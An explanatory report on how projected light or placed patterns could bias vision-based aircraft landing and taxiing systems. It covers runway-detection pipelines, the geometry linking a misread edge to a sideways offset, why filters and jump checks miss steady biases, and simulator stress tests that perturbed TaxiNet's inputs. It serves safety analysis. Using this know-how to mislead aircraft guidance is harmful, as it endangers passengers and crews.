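# Physical adversarial signage and light projections against vision-based aircraft landing systems

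## What does a vision-based landing system compute, and where is one in use?

A vision-based landing system estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway from camera images, to guide a pilot or an autopilot. Aircraft makers are developing such systems chiefly for airports without radio landing equipment, and as a fallback for when satellite navigation fails. Because the estimate depends on what the camera sees, someone who projects light onto a runway, or places a pattern on a sign or on the ground, might bias it and move the aircraft off the runway centreline it should follow. Researchers have tested attacks of this kind on cars, on drones and on neural networks that steer an aircraft along a runway. How far those results apply to an aircraft still in the air is less clear, and depends on how the landing system processes each image.

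### An ordinary approach

On a normal approach, the aircraft flies along the extended centreline and descends at about 3 degrees. The runway proper begins at the threshold, a painted line with a row of stripes behind it, and the pilot aims for a marked point 300 metres further on. The descent is shallow, so one nautical mile (1,852 metres) before the aiming point, the aircraft is only about 97 metres up. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) defines a cone around this path where a landing aircraft may reasonably be, with descent angles from 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and up to 4 degrees of deviation to either side.

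At a well-equipped airport, the instrument landing system (ILS) guides aircraft along the approach path with radio beams from the ground, one for left and right and one for up and down. Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, can provide similar guidance, usually with correction signals from a ground station or additional satellites. If the crew cannot see the runway by the time they must decide whether to land, or if the aircraft is not lined up with it, they break off the landing and climb away for another attempt, which is called a go-around.

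Airliners can already land automatically. Ducoffe and colleagues explain that airports use this procedure only in bad weather because the equipment is expensive to install and maintain, and the procedure reduces the number of landings per hour. They also consider future airliners with one pilot, who may not be able to handle every task alone in the last minutes before landing. *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, from the Airbus research unit Acubed, argues that an aircraft meant to land almost anywhere cannot rely on every airport having navigation equipment.

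Satellite guidance needs no equipment at the runway, but *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) lists jamming, spoofing (the broadcast of false satellite signals) and planned or unplanned outages as weaknesses. The report came out of a joint project between Daedalean, a Swiss avionics company, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. A camera needs no transmitter and works on a different principle from satellite guidance, so the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason. However, a camera-based system relies on the runway's appearance, which no one authenticates.

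### From one image to a guidance signal

Balduzzi and colleagues describe each part of the Daedalean system. A forward-looking camera takes six images a second, each of about 12 megapixels. A first neural network searches the whole image for runways and draws a box around each one. Conventional tracking software then links the boxes from frame to frame, drops detections that do not recur, and bridges short gaps in which the network misses the runway. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the software cuts out the area around its box and shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels.

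A second network measures the runway's geometry in this small picture. One method is to locate the four corners as keypoints, which are identifiable image points whose real positions are on record. With enough keypoints, the software can work out where the camera was. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), which takes its three stages of detection, keypoints and pose directly from Daedalean, suggests using the corners together with certain contour lines. Balduzzi and colleagues decided against corners alone because trees can hide them and the near ones leave the picture once the aircraft has crossed the threshold. A small error at one corner also becomes a large error in height, because the height estimate depends on the angle between the runway's two side lines. Their network therefore produces six other numbers: the two image coordinates of the vanishing point (where the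 side lines would meet), three angles, and a distance in pixels that locates the threshold.

It takes six numbers because the pose, the position and orientation of the aircraft relative to the runway, has six components: three of position and three of rotation. The conversion from image to pose is ordinary geometry, with no learning in it. But it needs one fact that no single image can supply. A narrow runway close by and a wide one far away can look identical. In the simplest case, with the runway straight ahead, the distance is

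Z = f × W / w

where W is the real width of the runway, w its width in pixels and f the focal length of the camera, also in pixels. The system looks up W in an onboard database. If the database lists a 30-metre runway as 33 metres wide, the computed distance comes out 10 per cent too long and the computed height 10 per cent too great. Angles do not change, however. The cross-track error, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, stretches by the same 10 per cent, so an aircraft exactly on the centreline still gets a reading of zero.

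To estimate how far each measurement can be trusted, Balduzzi and colleagues run four copies of the second network, trained the same way from different random starting points. For each of the six numbers, every copy gives an estimate and a variance, which measures the estimate's expected error. The system's answer is the mean of the four estimates. Its combined variance is the mean of the four variances plus the mean squared distance of the estimates from their average. The second part grows when the copies disagree, which tends to happen with images unlike those in training. This works only if the copies do not all go wrong in the same way, an assumption that Balduzzi and colleagues warn a developer has to justify.

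Poses estimated from single images are still noisy, so the last stage is a Kalman filter. It predicts the next pose from a model of the descent, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to measurements with low variance. If the network briefly loses the runway, the filter extrapolates from the last motion. The software then uses the filtered pose to compute two angles, the deviations from the centreline and from the glide path. A cockpit display can show these angles much as it shows an ILS signal, and an autopilot could use them for steering.

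The risk depends heavily on who receives the figures. In their hazard analysis, Balduzzi and colleagues class wrong guidance without a warning as a "major" failure when a pilot is flying in clear weather and can check the runway by eye. They class it as catastrophic for an aircraft with no pilot, unless an independent monitor catches the error.

Some research networks skip the intermediate geometry. TaxiNet, the best-known example in the attack literature, estimates cross-track and heading error from a wing-mounted camera while an aircraft rolls along a runway. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) analyse, for the FAA, a hypothetical system built around a network with the same task. The software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the image to greyscale, divides it into 128 squares and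 keeps one value for each square, the average of its 16 brightest pixels. Four small layers of artificial neurons turn these 128 values into two outputs, the sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway. The researchers who built the network kept it this small so that they could examine it with a formal verification tool.

TaxiNet's two outputs are enough on the ground, where height and distance to the threshold no longer matter. But the network computes them directly from the image, so no one can inspect the steps in between. With the Daedalean design, an engineer can draw the measured runway over the camera image and see whether the lines fit. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if they do, and the database is right, the pose must also be right, whatever happened inside the network. An engineer cannot check a direct network this way.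 Results from TaxiNet are therefore evidence about neural networks that look at runways, but they do not cover a system with separate detection, geometry and filtering.

### Where the technology stands in 2026

Airbus announced that it would demonstrate its Vision Landing Application at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, from 17 to 20 June 2026. The application uses onboard cameras to analyse runway features in real time. Airbus wants an "additional and independent positioning source" that would allow automatic landing at airports without advanced ground equipment and would keep working where GNSS does not. It describes the technology as research that is "far from commercial certification".

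The application follows a series of Airbus projects. ATTOL (Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing) began in June 2018. DragonFly followed in November 2020 with work on automated emergency operations and pilot assistance, and Optimate began in 2023 with an A350 cockpit on wheels. Optimate is due to end with an automated gate-to-gate flight on an A350 test aircraft. Airbus says ATTOL aimed to prove that an aircraft can move safely around an airport using image recognition, without ILS or similar ground equipment. Matthieu Gallas, who leads the company's work on autonomy, told Wormald in *Airbus's edge-AI vision could help pilots land jets without ground assistance* that the project had proved this. Airbus does not credit a landing to cameras alone in either account.

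Gallas also lists the hardware: several kinds of camera, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and high-precision satellite positioning (GNSS). Including GNSS is slightly at odds with the word "independent". Separate camera and GNSS estimates can be used to check each other, but once the software combines them into one position, that check is lost unless the designers also keep the separate estimates. Public descriptions of the Airbus system do not include this detail.

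None of the three programmes described here has been shown to be a certified system that lands an aircraft by camera alone. Airbus rules this out for its own application. The Daedalean software was a prototype in its design phase when it flew, and the system Paul and colleagues describe has not been built. In July 2026 they described automated landing as a possible future use of flight management systems, the computers that manage an airliner's route. These three programmes are not a survey of every certified aircraft.

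### The Florida flight tests

The most recent results from real approaches come from the Daedalean tests of 31 March 2021, so they describe an early prototype, not the state of the art. The FAA published its report on the tests on 23 May 2022, according to a company press release carried by AVweb (2022). Balduzzi and colleagues report two flights and eighteen approaches at airports on Florida's Atlantic coast, in a Cessna 182 with a camera under the right wing. The system sent its guidance to a tablet and a cockpit display, and FAA staff observed on board. A human pilot flew the aircraft, so the tests did not include an autonomous landing. The evaluation covered only the stretch from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the threshold.

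On the first approach, to a runway that had supplied training images, guidance began at about 1.9 nautical miles and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the way. The system measures sideways deviation from a point on the centreline 2 kilometres beyond the threshold, so at 0.3 nautical miles an angle of 0.3 degrees corresponds to roughly 13 metres, more than half the width of the 23-metre runway. The GPS track used for comparison also had an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres. We can conclude from this that the system found the runway and pointed the right way, but not that it would have held the aircraft on the centreline.

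During hard turns the system lost track of the runway for a few seconds, because the onboard computer could run the detection network only once every 1.4 seconds. At Vero Beach, an airport absent from the training data, two of the four approaches on the first flight went well. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system never locked onto the right one and gave no guidance. On the second flight, the runway width in the database was slightly wrong, so the distance and height estimates were too low, but the glide path angle stayed within 0.3 degrees, as expected from the geometry.

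As the light faded, the system picked up the runway later and later, and on the last landing it did not engage. FAA pilots said they could still see the runway when the system could not detect it. Low light was outside the operating limits, which require daytime, visibility of at least 4 kilometres and the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon.

In cruise, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges, whose outline resembled a runway with its two ends. On two approaches of the second flight, it placed its track outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues report these errors in an appendix, while in the main text they describe good performance "despite the challenging conditions" at Vero Beach. The team had switched off the component meant to reject unfamiliar images because it was unfinished. They add that the newer version recognises the situation easily,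 but that version did not fly that day. Nobody had tried to deceive the camera in any of these cases, but they show that ordinary scenery can pass for a runway and that a wrong track can reach the display when no check rejects it.

### The images behind the networks

A neural network for landing learns from thousands of labelled images, and until 2023 researchers outside industry had hardly any. Ducoffe and colleagues found no public dataset of images showing runways from an approaching aircraft's viewpoint. The two LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) datasets have since filled much of that gap.

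| | LARD (2023) | LARD 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 14,433 for training, 2,315 for testing | about 110,000 |
| Origin | Google Earth Studio; about a hundred frames of real landing video in the test set | Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and two flight simulators |
| Airports | 16 for training, 40 in the synthetic test images | 260, many with several runways |
| Part of the approach | 3 to 0.08 nautical miles before the aiming point | 6,000 to 280 metres before the threshold |
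| Sideways range | 4 degrees either side | 3 degrees either side |

The labels in the first set are the pixel coordinates of the four runway corners. The software computes these from the known camera position for synthetic images, but a person has to mark them by hand in real video, which is why there are few real frames. The first set dealt with only one runway at a time, a serious limitation that the second corrects. Bougacha and colleagues note that airports with two or more runways handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic, and the Vero Beach approaches show the effect a parallel runway can have. They also use half the airports for training and the other half for testing, so that a network cannot score well by memorizing the airports.

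Accurate labels were harder to produce than a large number of them. Runway coordinates in public databases are often off by several metres, and the same coordinates fall on slightly different spots in each of the five image sources. Bougacha and colleagues say that an error of a few metres at a corner makes a label useless, so they remeasured the runway ends for every source.

Both datasets contain only images of runways in clear daylight and good weather. The first also excludes images in which any part of the runway is hidden, and the second excludes those with badly degraded or missing markings. These rules are sensible for a benchmark, but they limit the training data almost entirely to clean, well-marked runways. A network's high score on these images is therefore no evidence of how it would behave if someone tampered with the scene.

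### Terms for attacks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. For example, an attacker who can edit an image file of a stop sign might change the pixel values too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network that reads road signs report a speed limit. A digital attack like this on an aircraft would require access to the onboard computer or its data connections.

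A physical attack avoids that step by changing the scene the camera sees rather than the image data. A printed sticker glued onto the stop sign is an adversarial patch, which is a printed or painted pattern, confined to one area, that is meant to mislead a vision model. A projection attack casts light onto a surface in the scene, for example by shining the pattern onto the sign from a distance. Physical attacks are harder to make work than digital ones because the pattern has to keep working despite the camera's limits and changes in distance, viewing angle and daylight. An approaching aircraft's distance and viewing angle change constantly.

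Nobody had arranged the river with two bridges, so it was not an adversarial example. Accidental errors like this tend to vary from one approach to the next, and engineers can estimate how often they occur for safety calculations. But an attacker picks the runway and the moment, and may be able to push the error in a chosen direction, so the failure rate in normal operation is of little use for estimating the risk of an attack.

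Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can calculate which change to the image would shift the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs and must either use trial and error or develop the pattern on a substitute model and hope it works on the real one. Ducoffe and colleagues noted in 2023 that Daedalean had published neither its networks nor its training data. Bougacha and colleagues, however, released their runway detectors for anyone to download. Independent researchers therefore do white-box work on open research models, and each experiment's results would have to be tested separately on a closed commercial system to see whether they hold there.

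## How does a misread runway edge move the aircraft off the centreline?

A false pattern on or beside a runway can push an aircraft sideways only by causing a measurement error. If the landing system places one runway edge a few metres from its true position, it miscalculates the aircraft's position and steers by the result. The aircraft's response then changes the next image. The size of the effect can be worked out with simple geometry and a little control theory, whatever kind of neural network made the mistake.

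### Sideways position from two edges

Consider a level camera that points straight along a flat runway, at height h above the surface and at a sideways distance y from the centreline, positive to the right. This y is the cross-track error. A point on the ground at sideways position x lies x − y to the right of the camera and h below it. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (2023) sets out the general rule for projecting such a point into an image: shift and rotate it into the camera's own frame, then divide its sideways and vertical coordinates by its distance Z. Here, the point appears f(x − y)/Z pixels to the right of the vanishing point and fh/Z pixels below it, where f is the focal length in pixels. Dividing the first by the second removes both f and Z:

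s = (x − y) / h

This ratio is the image slope of the edge. It is the same for every point along the edge, so the edge appears as a straight line running to the vanishing point. A slope of zero means the line points straight down in the image, and a larger slope means it leans further to the side.

If the runway has width W, its edges are at x = −W/2 and x = W/2. Adding their two slopes, sL and sR, cancels the width and leaves −2y/h. Hence

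y = −h(sL + sR) / 2

When the aircraft is on the centreline, the edges lean equally to either side and the sum is zero.

An aircraft 60 metres up on a 3-degree descent, exactly on the centreline of a 45-metre-wide runway, is about 845 metres short of the threshold. The two slopes are −22.5/60 and 22.5/60, or −0.375 and 0.375. If the system reads the right edge 5 metres too far to the right, the right slope becomes 27.5/60, or 0.458, and the formula gives y = −2.5. The computed position is 2.5 metres left of the centreline, so the autopilot steers right until the computed error reaches zero, which happens when the aircraft is 2.5 metres right of the centreline. There, the left edge is 25 metres away and the right edge is 20, but the system reads the right edge as 25 metres away, so the two slopes cancel.

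The aircraft moves by half the edge error because the formula averages the two edges. If the system had lost the left edge and relied on the right edge and a runway width from its database, the aircraft would move by the full 5 metres.

*A vision-based control solution for autonomous approach and landing of an airliner* (Kraïem, Cassaro and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Airbus and ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, that was tested on a simulated Boeing 747. The software doesn't measure each edge separately. It removes the perspective from the runway image and searches for the axis of symmetry, the same midline that the two slopes define. A misread edge would probably pull this axis sideways too, but the software chooses the best-supported of several candidate lines, so the shift may not be exactly half the edge error.

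### Roll, heading and height

The formula assumes a level camera, so roll causes large errors. An uncorrected camera tilt of 1 degree turns both edges in the same direction in the picture, and at 60 metres the formula converts this into a false offset of about 1.2 metres. The error grows with height. *Rudder Augmented Trajectory Correction for Small UAV to Minimize Lateral Image Errors* (2017), a thesis on small drones that photograph the ground, models it as the height times the tangent of the bank angle and notes that it can quickly become the largest error as the drone climbs. Aircraft carry sensors that measure roll, and Kraïem and colleagues use those measurements to predict where the centreline should appear. Any fault in the roll correction will matter most while the aircraft is banking, which it must do to move sideways.

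Heading causes little error if the software measures slopes from the vanishing point's actual position in the picture. In a crosswind the nose points slightly into the wind, so the camera rarely points straight down the runway. Turning a level camera by 5 degrees moves the vanishing point across the picture but changes the slopes measured from it by only 0.4 per cent. If the software instead assumes that the vanishing point is in the middle of the picture, one degree of unrecognised heading shifts everything at the threshold, 845 metres away, by almost 15 metres.

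The formula also needs the aircraft's height, which can come from an altimeter or from the runway itself, since the difference between the two slopes is W/h. In the example, the misread edge makes the runway look 50 metres wide. A system that derives its height from the picture would then compute a height of 54 metres instead of 60, and a sideways offset of 2.25 metres instead of 2.5.

*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2021) describes a landing system built at the University of Michigan and tested in a flight simulator. Height was the weak point of its camera-based estimates, and the mean height error fell from 0.69 to 0.03 metres when a barometer supplied the height instead. The source of the height matters less for sideways guidance, because a wrong height, like a wrong runway width in the database, does not change a reading of zero.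 In the example, the aircraft therefore still settles 2.5 metres to the right. However, the extra 5 metres of apparent width is a clue that a self-check could use.

### From pixels to metres

A network's ordinary errors are in pixels, and a pixel covers more ground at greater distances. At distance Z, one pixel corresponds to Z/f metres, where f is the focal length in pixels. With an illustrative focal length of 2,000 pixels, that is 0.42 metres at 845 metres and 2.5 metres at 5 kilometres. If the software shrinks the image before measuring it, as Daedalean's does, each remaining pixel covers more ground.

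The 5-metre error in the example would be about 12 pixels at full resolution, which is large for a clean simulated runway. Shoouri and colleagues measured a mean sideways error of 0.28 metres over the last 800 metres of the approach. Kraïem and colleagues report errors that averaged zero in bright conditions, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 metres. In darker images the errors reached nearly 2 metres, mainly when the aircraft was further from the runway, as expected from the scaling.

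An error of a fixed number of pixels therefore shrinks, in metres, as the aircraft approaches. But if the network mistakes a false line on the ground 5 metres outside the real edge for the edge itself, the error is 5 metres at any distance. The 2023 paper on certified state estimation treats an image as the sum of runway pixels and all other pixels. Here, the network has assigned some of the other pixels to the runway. The gap between the real and false lines widens in the image during the descent, which gives a good network a better chance of telling them apart, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

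### Where the control loop settles

If the measured cross-track error has a constant bias b, the system measures y + b when the true error is y. The controller steers until y + b = 0, which leaves the aircraft at y = −b. In the example, b is −2.5 metres, so the aircraft ends up at +2.5 metres.

Kraïem and colleagues convert their position estimate into the two deviation signals that an ILS receiver would supply, so that an airliner can keep its certified guidance laws. The autopilot sets a bank angle from the sideways deviation and its rate of change. Because it receives no image, it cannot correct an error in the deviation and responds to a biased value exactly as it would to a true one.

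A more elaborate controller does not help either. Shoouri and colleagues use one with an integral term, which adds up past errors and strengthens the correction for as long as any error remains. This removes the offset that a steady disturbance, such as a crosswind, would otherwise leave. But the term adds up measured errors, so it holds the aircraft at −b more firmly.

An offset of 2.5 metres would not by itself take an aircraft off a 45-metre-wide runway, which extends 22.5 metres to either side of the centreline. Kraïem and colleagues describe touchdown offsets of typically less than 3 metres on such a runway as minor. Boeing set a tighter limit for TaxiNet on the ground, requiring it to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). How serious a bias is depends on the width of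 the runway, the spacing of the aircraft's wheels and any other errors in the same direction, such as those caused by wind.

Treating b as constant is also a simplification. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, mapped TaxiNet's errors in a simulator and found them unusually large when the aircraft was near the side of the runway and facing away from the centreline, because little of the runway was then in view. If the bias grows as the aircraft moves off the centreline, the aircraft can drift further than the first wrong reading suggests, whereas a shrinking bias means it stops drifting earlier. An engineer therefore cannot work out the final position from the network's errors on a set of still images, and needs a closed-loop test in which the model's output steers the aircraft and the aircraft's motion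 changes the next image.

### A heading bias also moves the aircraft sideways

A bias in TaxiNet's heading output shifts the aircraft too. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the steering law for a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres a second:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here φ is the steering angle, p the cross-track error and θ the heading error. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) confirms that the network's outputs are in metres and degrees. The heading term provides damping by straightening the aircraft as it nears the centreline, so that it does not swing across to the other side.

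In the motion equations of Katz and colleagues, the sideways position changes in proportion to sin θ and the heading in proportion to tan φ. The aircraft can roll steadily along a line parallel to the centreline only if its true heading error and its steering angle are both zero. Suppose now that the network adds a bias bp to the cross-track error and bθ to the heading error. The steering angle is zero when

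0.74(p + bp) + 0.44bθ = 0

which gives p = −bp − 0.59bθ. With no sideways bias at all, a heading bias of 1 degree leaves the aircraft about 0.6 metres from the centreline. At that point the steering that the real offset calls for exactly cancels the steering that the false heading calls for. A heading bias of 2.5 degrees would use up the whole of Boeing's 1.5 metres. The unit matters when comparing papers: anyone who put the heading into this law in radians would get an offset of 1 centimetre for the same 1-degree bias.

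*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) still uses the taxiing task as a benchmark, but the figure of 0.59 is specific to this steering law and does not apply to an aircraft in the air. The same trade-off between heading and position occurs in any controller that adds the two errors, including Shoouri and colleagues' controller. Kraïem and colleagues' autopilot has no separate heading term, so a heading bias could affect its sideways guidance only by first distorting the position estimate.

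### One bad frame and a lasting bias

An aircraft is heavy and takes time to respond, so a single misread image hardly moves it. Suppose TaxiNet misjudges the sideways position by 2.5 metres in one image, and the error lasts a sixth of a second, the interval between images in the Daedalean system. According to the equations of Katz and colleagues, the aircraft moves about 4 centimetres before the controller brings it back. If the same error occurs in every image, the aircraft moves the full 2.5 metres.

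Filtering widens the difference. In its simplest form, a Kalman filter updates its estimate by the rule

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The bracket is the residual, the difference between a measurement and the value predicted from the current estimate. K, which lies between 0 and 1, reflects how heavily the filter relies on the measurement. With K = 0.1, one measurement that is wrong by 2.5 metres shifts the estimate by 0.25 metres, and the good measurements that follow remove most of the shift. If the measurements stay wrong and the filter has no other source of position, the estimate shifts by about two thirds of the bias after ten images and eventually by all of it. The residual meanwhile falls towards zero, so the estimate appears more accurate by the filter's own figures as it settles on the wrong value.

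Designers can add a rule that rejects sudden jumps in a landmark's position. Shoouri and colleagues compare the position of each detected landmark, such as a runway corner, with its position in the previous frame. If it has moved too far, they discard the detection and use the filter's prediction. This removes isolated mistakes, but it cannot catch an error that was already present when tracking began.

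Motion sensors do not reveal a steady offset either. Kraïem and colleagues combine the camera measurements with inertial data, which work well for detecting movements that the aircraft cannot have made. But an aircraft flying parallel to the centreline, 2.5 metres to one side, has the same speed, heading and acceleration as one flying along it. Their image software could even reinforce a mistake, because it recentres its search area on the detected centreline. They limit this risk by periodically comparing the search area with the one expected from the aircraft's estimated position, but a biased measurement may have shifted that estimate too.

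Random errors can move the aircraft off the centreline. In *SAVER*, Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) added random noise to every pixel of TaxiNet's input. After 100 metres of simulated taxiing, the aircraft was less than 90 per cent likely to be within 1 metre of the centreline. Bias may have caused part of this deviation, because a neural network is nonlinear and noise that averages out across the pixels may not average out in the network's output.

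### Less time near the ground

An error that disappears early in the approach does little damage, because the aircraft has time to return to the centreline. At an assumed approach speed of 70 metres a second, an aircraft on a 3-degree path descends 3.7 metres a second. It would reach the ground in about 16 seconds from a height of 60 metres, and in about 4 seconds from 15 metres, where Kraïem and colleagues begin the flare (the raising of the nose that softens the touchdown).

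To move sideways by a distance d and finish with no sideways speed, the aircraft has to accelerate for half of the available time t and slow down for the other half. The acceleration it needs is

a = 4d / t²

Correcting a 2.5-metre offset in 16 seconds takes a bank of about 0.2 degrees. Correcting it in 4 seconds takes about 3.5 degrees, first one way and then the other, close to the ground, because a quarter of the time requires sixteen times the acceleration. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the time the aircraft needs to roll and the time the filter needs to discard the old bias. Kraïem and colleagues describe the sideways response of the Boeing 747 as "inherently sluggish".

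Shoouri and colleagues list tolerable errors of 6.5 metres in sideways position, 2.5 degrees in heading and 2 degrees in roll, but these figures don't show that an aircraft will land on the centreline. They come from a tool that searches for disturbances that make a landing break its specification. The tool tried only five samples for each error size, and the requirement at stake in all three cases was a limit on sideways speed of about 1.5 metres a second. The specification also limits sideways position, and this limit narrows towards the runway, but at the threshold it still allows about 106 metres to either side. An aircraft with a steady bias of 2.5 metres could therefore meet the whole specification and still touch down off the centreline.

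### A shifted runway and a missing one

When the network fails to find the runway, the software can detect the failure because no measurement arrives. The filter can bridge a short gap, but its estimate grows more uncertain with each missing image. The system should withdraw its guidance once that uncertainty passes a preset limit. If the crew cannot see the runway and no other aid can take over, the aircraft should go around.

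A lost detection is safe only if the system recognises it and something else takes over, and research prototypes do not always include this last step. In the simulation of Kraïem and colleagues, a validity signal indicates when the runway is lost, and the autopilot then continues the landing with the exact position from the simulator. That is reasonable in a test of guidance laws, but a real aircraft has no such reference. Shoouri and colleagues saw landings fail when the aircraft swung so strongly that the runway left the picture and the estimator stopped giving sensible values.

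A shifted runway sets off none of this. The network finds a runway in every image and the filter's residuals stay small. Once the aircraft has moved to its new line, the cockpit display shows it on the centreline, just as it would on a good approach. The usual ways of scoring a runway detector can also miss the problem. In the example, a box around the misread runway would be 50 metres wide instead of 45 and would still overlap the true one by 90 per cent, which many object-detection tests would count as a success.

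Go-arounds use fuel and time, and someone who only wanted to disrupt an airport might be satisfied with causing them. They are still better than following a shifted runway detection, because crews train for them and the aircraft climbs away from the ground. Designers influence how often each outcome occurs when they decide how certain a detection must be before the system uses it. A stricter setting rejects more shifted detections, but it also rejects more doubtful images at airports where nothing is wrong, so guidance is lost more often and crews make more unnecessary go-arounds.

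## How have runway-following networks failed in tests?

Nobody appears to have published a test of a projected pattern or an altered airport sign against a vision-based system that was guiding an aircraft in to land. Searches of research papers, web pages and news on 4 December 2026 found none. This result is provisional because the searches did not specifically cover attacks on detectors trained with the LARD images, or patches placed in TaxiNet's scenes. The closest result involving a sign comes from a simulated drone that had to land on one of two roofs. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that the drone often picked the crowded roof when a sign there carried misleading text. But the drone's software used a language model to interpret written words and was not following a runway.

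The remaining evidence is indirect and comes mostly from simulators, where researchers have altered TaxiNet's input images, changed the light and weather around the aircraft, or added errors to a landing aircraft's position estimates. One group has also attacked still images of runways seen from the approach.

### A search for the worst disturbance

TaxiNet steers well on clean images. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) reports 400 simulated taxi runs under four cloud conditions, starting up to 5 metres from the centreline and up to 20 degrees off heading. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline, and never much more than 1 metre. The network was very small, with 128 brightness values as input and 32 hidden neurons.

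They then looked for the smallest image disturbances that would make this network fail, using adaptive stress testing. This method uses reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances by trial and error, rather than to improve the controller. The reward is higher for runs in which the aircraft ends up more than 10 metres from the centreline within 200 metres of taxiing.

A search over 128 brightness values at every step would take far too long, so Julian and colleagues split the problem. For an image x and a permitted strength δ, a verification tool called Marabou calculates the disturbance x̃ that shifts the network's output f the most:

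maximise f(x + x̃) − f(x), with no brightness value changed by more than δ

The learning program then only has to set the strength and direction of the push for each image, which requires no information about how the simulator works. But Marabou requires access to the network's internals, so an attacker using this method would be making a white-box attack.

Brightness runs from 0 to 1 in these tests. At a disturbance strength of 0.02, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline. The search still found no failure at 0.027, but at 0.028, about 7 steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, it found a sequence of 26 disturbed images that took the aircraft past the 10-metre limit. At 0.04, a sequence of 11 images was enough.

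Random disturbances had far less effect. When Julian and colleagues drew 5,000 random disturbances of strength 0.035 for an image and kept the most effective one, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline.

A constant measurement bias leaves an aircraft at a fixed offset. The search found that, at a strength of 0.035, changing the direction in which the output was pushed took the aircraft off the pavement, while pushing it constantly in one direction did not. In some runs the aircraft swung back and forth across the centreline, further each time. Testing a controller only with constant errors could miss such failures.

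The disturbed images also hinted at the cause. Many different camera images would shrink to the same 128 values, so Julian and colleagues reconstructed one plausible version by changing the brightness of the original. In that version, the lines along the edges of the pavement were so dark that they were hard to see. The network was also easier to mislead when the aircraft crossed the centreline in the gap between two painted dashes. When the team replayed the disturbances from other starting points, only the aircraft that crossed in a gap reached the edge of the pavement.

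Worn or dirty edge lines might have a similar effect, although these tests did not include them. The finding about gaps probably matters less on approach. A wing camera close to the ground has few dashes in its near view, while a camera on approach has the whole runway in view, and a system like Daedalean's measures the runway's outline.

Julian and colleagues describe their method as a search for the most likely failure, but they assumed the probabilities, using a normal distribution centred on zero that makes small disturbances more likely than large ones. Under this assumption, the 11 strong disturbances were more likely than the 26 weaker ones. They cite skid marks, puddles and paint spots as motivation, but do not measure how often such things change an image by this much. They also calculated a new disturbance for each image, which a fixed mark on the ground cannot reproduce. The result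 shows how small a change can defeat this network when someone controls every input value, but a physical attack would probably need a larger change.

### Random noise in every pixel

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues used random noise and did not search for the most harmful noise. Their aircraft started 5 metres from the centreline, pointing 10 degrees off, and had 20 seconds to return. To reach the required 90 per cent probability of success, they had to widen the allowed distance from the centreline from 1 metre to 1.9 metres.

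They chose the number of runs with a statistical bound that holds for any distribution of outcomes:

N ≥ ln(2/β) / 2ε²

Here ε is the permitted error in the estimated probability and β is the chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, N is 381 runs, which took two hours to simulate. The estimate is rather coarse, because the true probability may differ from it by 10 percentage points. A second method needs only 126 runs and takes the largest offset among them, which gave a limit of 2.25 metres.

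The paper does not report the same runs without noise. Julian and colleagues' noise-free runs are a rough substitute, because they lasted just as long and began from similar positions. Those runs ended within about 1 metre of the centreline, so the noise probably added roughly another metre of error, though the steering laws differ and the networks may too.

Across the two papers, pixel changes calculated to cause an offset led to one of more than 10 metres, while random changes of about the same size led to an offset of a metre or two. The random noise had a variance of 50, so a typical change was about 7 grey levels if the pixels run from 0 to 255. This is close to the strength at which Julian and colleagues' search first succeeded.

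Noise like this crudely imitates a poor camera or a bad data link and does not correspond to any change on the runway. It is severe even as an imitation, because each input value averages 16 camera pixels, which would partly cancel out ordinary sensor noise before it reached the network.

### Light, shadows and a crossing runway

Changes to the scene are closer to what an aircraft might meet at an airport. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, researchers from Boeing and two Californian universities used the VerifAI toolkit to vary the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position in a flight simulator. TaxiNet then steered the aircraft for 30 seconds. Boeing supplied the network without telling the university team which images had trained it, so the team could not know in advance which conditions those images lacked.

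The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off heading. Because it could start outside Boeing's 1.5-metre limit, the test gave it 10 seconds to come within the limit and required it to stay there. It succeeded in 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. The team then repeated failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The controller passed every time, so all the failures came from the network.

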